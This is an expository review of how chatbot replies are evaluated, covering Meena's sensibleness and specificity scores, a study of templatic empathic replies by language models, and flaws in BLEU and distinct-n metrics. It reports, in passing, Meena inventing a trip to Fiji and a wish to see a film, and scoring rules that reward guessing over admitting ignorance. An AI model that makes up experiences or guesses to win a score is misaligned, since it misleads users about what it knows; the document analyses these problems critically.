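GenericBot, a program with two fixed replies, scored higher than DialoGPT, a model trained on Reddit exchanges, on whether its replies made sense. DialoGPT scored higher when specificity was also counted. Tuning a chatbot for sensible replies alone would therefore reward it for giving generic ones. DialoGPT's published code lacked the procedure for choosing replies, so Adiwardana and colleagues wrote their own and had to leave out its MMI reranking.

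People's replies were not specific 31% of the time, which Adiwardana and colleagues put down to a momentary lack of ideas, interest or knowledge. A system that always gave specific replies would therefore be less like a person.

In open-ended conversations, Meena scored 72%, or 79% with better decoding and a filter against repeating itself, while people scored 86%. The labels are rough, since judges agreed on sense 76% of the time and on specificity 66% of the time. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.42 for sense and 0.30 for specificity, where 1 is perfect.

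Probable replies are not always bad, and Meena benefited from a moderate preference for them. The program draws 20 replies at random and returns the most probable, which scored about ten points higher than returning a single random reply. Returning the most probable of 400 gave less sensible replies than returning the most probable of 20.

### Formulaic sympathy

Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, provide the best reason to doubt that people dislike formula. They collected Reddit posts from people seeking support and compared human replies with those of language models, in two studies:

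- In the first, 27 people with degrees in psychology or related fields wrote 290 replies to 101 posts. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 each answered every post.
- In the second, the human replies were the top-voted comments of at least 100 words on 1,000 posts. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 wrote 2,962 replies.

People in the first study, and a language model in the second, labelled each passage of a reply with one of ten tactics, such as validating the person's feelings, paraphrasing what they had written, giving advice, or describing a similar personal experience. Each reply then became a string of letters, with P for paraphrasing and V for validation, for example, and the researchers searched for a pattern that fitted as many strings as possible.

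The pattern may open with an expression of emotion ("I'm so sorry to hear that"). Paraphrasing and validation follow, in any order and number. The pattern then alternates advice and information tied to the person's situation with encouragement.

| Writers | Replies that fit the template | Part of a fitting reply it covers | Empathy rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with psychology degrees | 40% | 82% | 3.71 |
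| GPT-4 Turbo | 83% | 85% | 4.18 |
| Llama 3.1 | 85% | 90% | 4.14 |
| Qwen2.5 | 90% | 92% | 4.20 |
| Reddit commenters | 6% | 90% | not rated |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 88% | not rated |
| Llama 3.3 | 83% | 91% | not rated |
| Qwen3 | 60% | 81% | not rated |

The template still covered most of the models' replies in the second study, which is the fairer test because the researchers fitted the template to the first. The gap with Reddit commenters is partly because they told a story of their own in 68% of their comments, which the template doesn't include. None of the models in the first study did this, and any personal story from a program would be made up. The instructions also differed. All the models received the same prompt to write 100 to 150 words as a peer supporter, while the hired writers had to answer as a close friend at any length.

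Five hundred people rated the replies without knowing who had written them, and found the models' replies clearly more empathic than the human ones. Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that the models have learned a template that people like. Their data do not establish this, because they report no test of whether replies that fit the template get higher ratings. The psychology graduates' replies would allow such a test, because 40% of them fit the template without being written by a machine.

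The ratings also barely reflect the drawbacks of a template, because each person rated between four and eight replies by several writers and had little chance to notice that one writer always follows the same pattern. Gueorguieva and colleagues expect the pattern to become noticeable only after repeated use. They also warn that a model which validates everyone in the same order adapts less to the situation and may validate people who are wrong.

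This matters for post-training, where developers often collect preferences between single answers. If raters judge each sympathetic reply in isolation, they don't see the repetition, so the structure they like best tends to win and the model learns to use it for everyone. A study could measure the effect of this repetition directly by having people confide in the same assistant for several weeks and comparing a fixed structure with a varied one.

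### Word overlap and perplexity

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so most of the studies in the earlier sections relied on BLEU and the distinct scores. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, by Liu and colleagues (2016), is the usual reference on the weakness of BLEU. See and colleagues cite it and a later study for the finding that word-overlap scores correlate little or not at all with human judgments of dialogue.

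BLEU can reward a generic reply for using the words that most replies contain. Suppose someone asks "Where are my keys?" and the human reply is "I don't know, look in the car". If one model replies "I don't know", all its words and word pairs match, and its BLEU score, counting single words and pairs, is 0.26 after the penalty for shortness. If another model replies "On the kitchen table", only "the" matches and its score is zero, even though this reply is more helpful if the keys are there.

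The 2016 Twitter experiment contains a hint of the same mismatch. The better of the two translation systems had a slightly higher BLEU score than the ordinary dialogue model with beam search, but it lost to MMI-bidi by a much wider margin than that model did in the human comparison.

Perplexity was a better guide to human judgments in the Meena study. Adiwardana and colleagues trained many versions of the model on the same data and used the same decoding for all of them. Differences in perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in the human scores. Versions that predicted human replies better also gave more sensible and more specific replies. This weakens the old complaint that maximum likelihood is the wrong training objective, at least for a large model that samples its replies. But perplexity can't reveal a bad decoding method, because it measures only the model's probabilities. It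 would be the same if the program always returned the single most probable reply.

### Distinct scores and the size of the test

A simpler defect of distinct-1 and distinct-2 is that they fall as the test set grows. Csaky and colleagues found that this happens even with human replies.

Imagine a writer who picks every word at random from the same 1,000 words. The expected number of different words in a text of $N$ words is $1000\,(1-0.999^{N})$, so distinct-1 depends heavily on how much the writer produces:

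| Words written | Different words | Distinct-1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 |

The writer's habits are the same in every row, so a lower score need not mean more repetition.

The definition of distinct-2 also varies. Csaky and colleagues divide the number of different word pairs by the total number of pairs rather than the total number of words, so a single three-word reply such as "I'm cooking dinner" scores 1 instead of 0.67. The difference shrinks as replies get longer.

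A higher score is not always better, either. Random words from a dictionary would score higher than any human writer on both measures. In See and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot version with the rarest vocabulary used words almost twice as rare as people's on average, and crowdworkers found it less engaging than nearly every other version. A more useful target is the score of human replies to the same messages, cut to the same total number of words as the chatbot's.

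### When "I don't know" is the right answer

"I don't know" is a poor answer to "What is your name?" but a good one to "Will it snow on this day next year?" The MMI score can partly distinguish these cases. Suppose people answer the snow question with "I don't know" 50% of the time and "Yes, definitely" 2% of the time, while in general they give these replies 1% and 0.1% of the time, respectively. With $\lambda=0.5$, "I don't know" scores 1.61 and "Yes, definitely" scores −0.46. The score penalises replies that are common in general, but a reply can still score well if the question makes it likely enough.

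In harder cases, the right reply depends on what the speaker knows. If a traveller asks when the next train leaves, someone who has read the timetable should give the time, and someone who hasn't should admit it. A model trained on both replies learns how often people know the answer, not whether it knows the answer itself. Counting stock phrases can't separate an honest "I don't know" from an evasive one, because that also depends on what the speaker knows.

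Scoring rules can favor guessing over an honest "I don't know." In the Meena test, that reply gets half a point because it makes sense but is not specific. A specific answer gets a full point if the judges accept it and nothing if they find it wrong. Guessing therefore gives a higher expected score whenever the guess has more than a 50% chance of being accepted.

Judges also accept claims that they can't check. When a conversation turned to Fiji, the chatbot Meena replied that it had been there once, and the judges labelled this sensible and specific, although a chatbot can't travel.

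A rule that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know" makes guessing worthwhile at any chance of success. This is the usual form of the automatic checks in post-training. If a wrong answer instead costs $c$ points, guessing pays only when the chance $p$ of being right satisfies

$$p-(1-p)\,c>0,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, the program should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. The right penalty depends on the use, since a wrong film recommendation does less harm than a wrong dose of medicine.

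A reply that admits ignorance can also be specific. In a conversation that Adiwardana and colleagues printed, a person planned to watch an Oscar-nominated film that evening and asked for a suggestion. Meena replied that it was not very familiar with recent Oscar winners, but that it had wanted to see *The Grand Budapest Hotel*. The wish was made up, but the film did have Oscar nominations, and the person could watch it.
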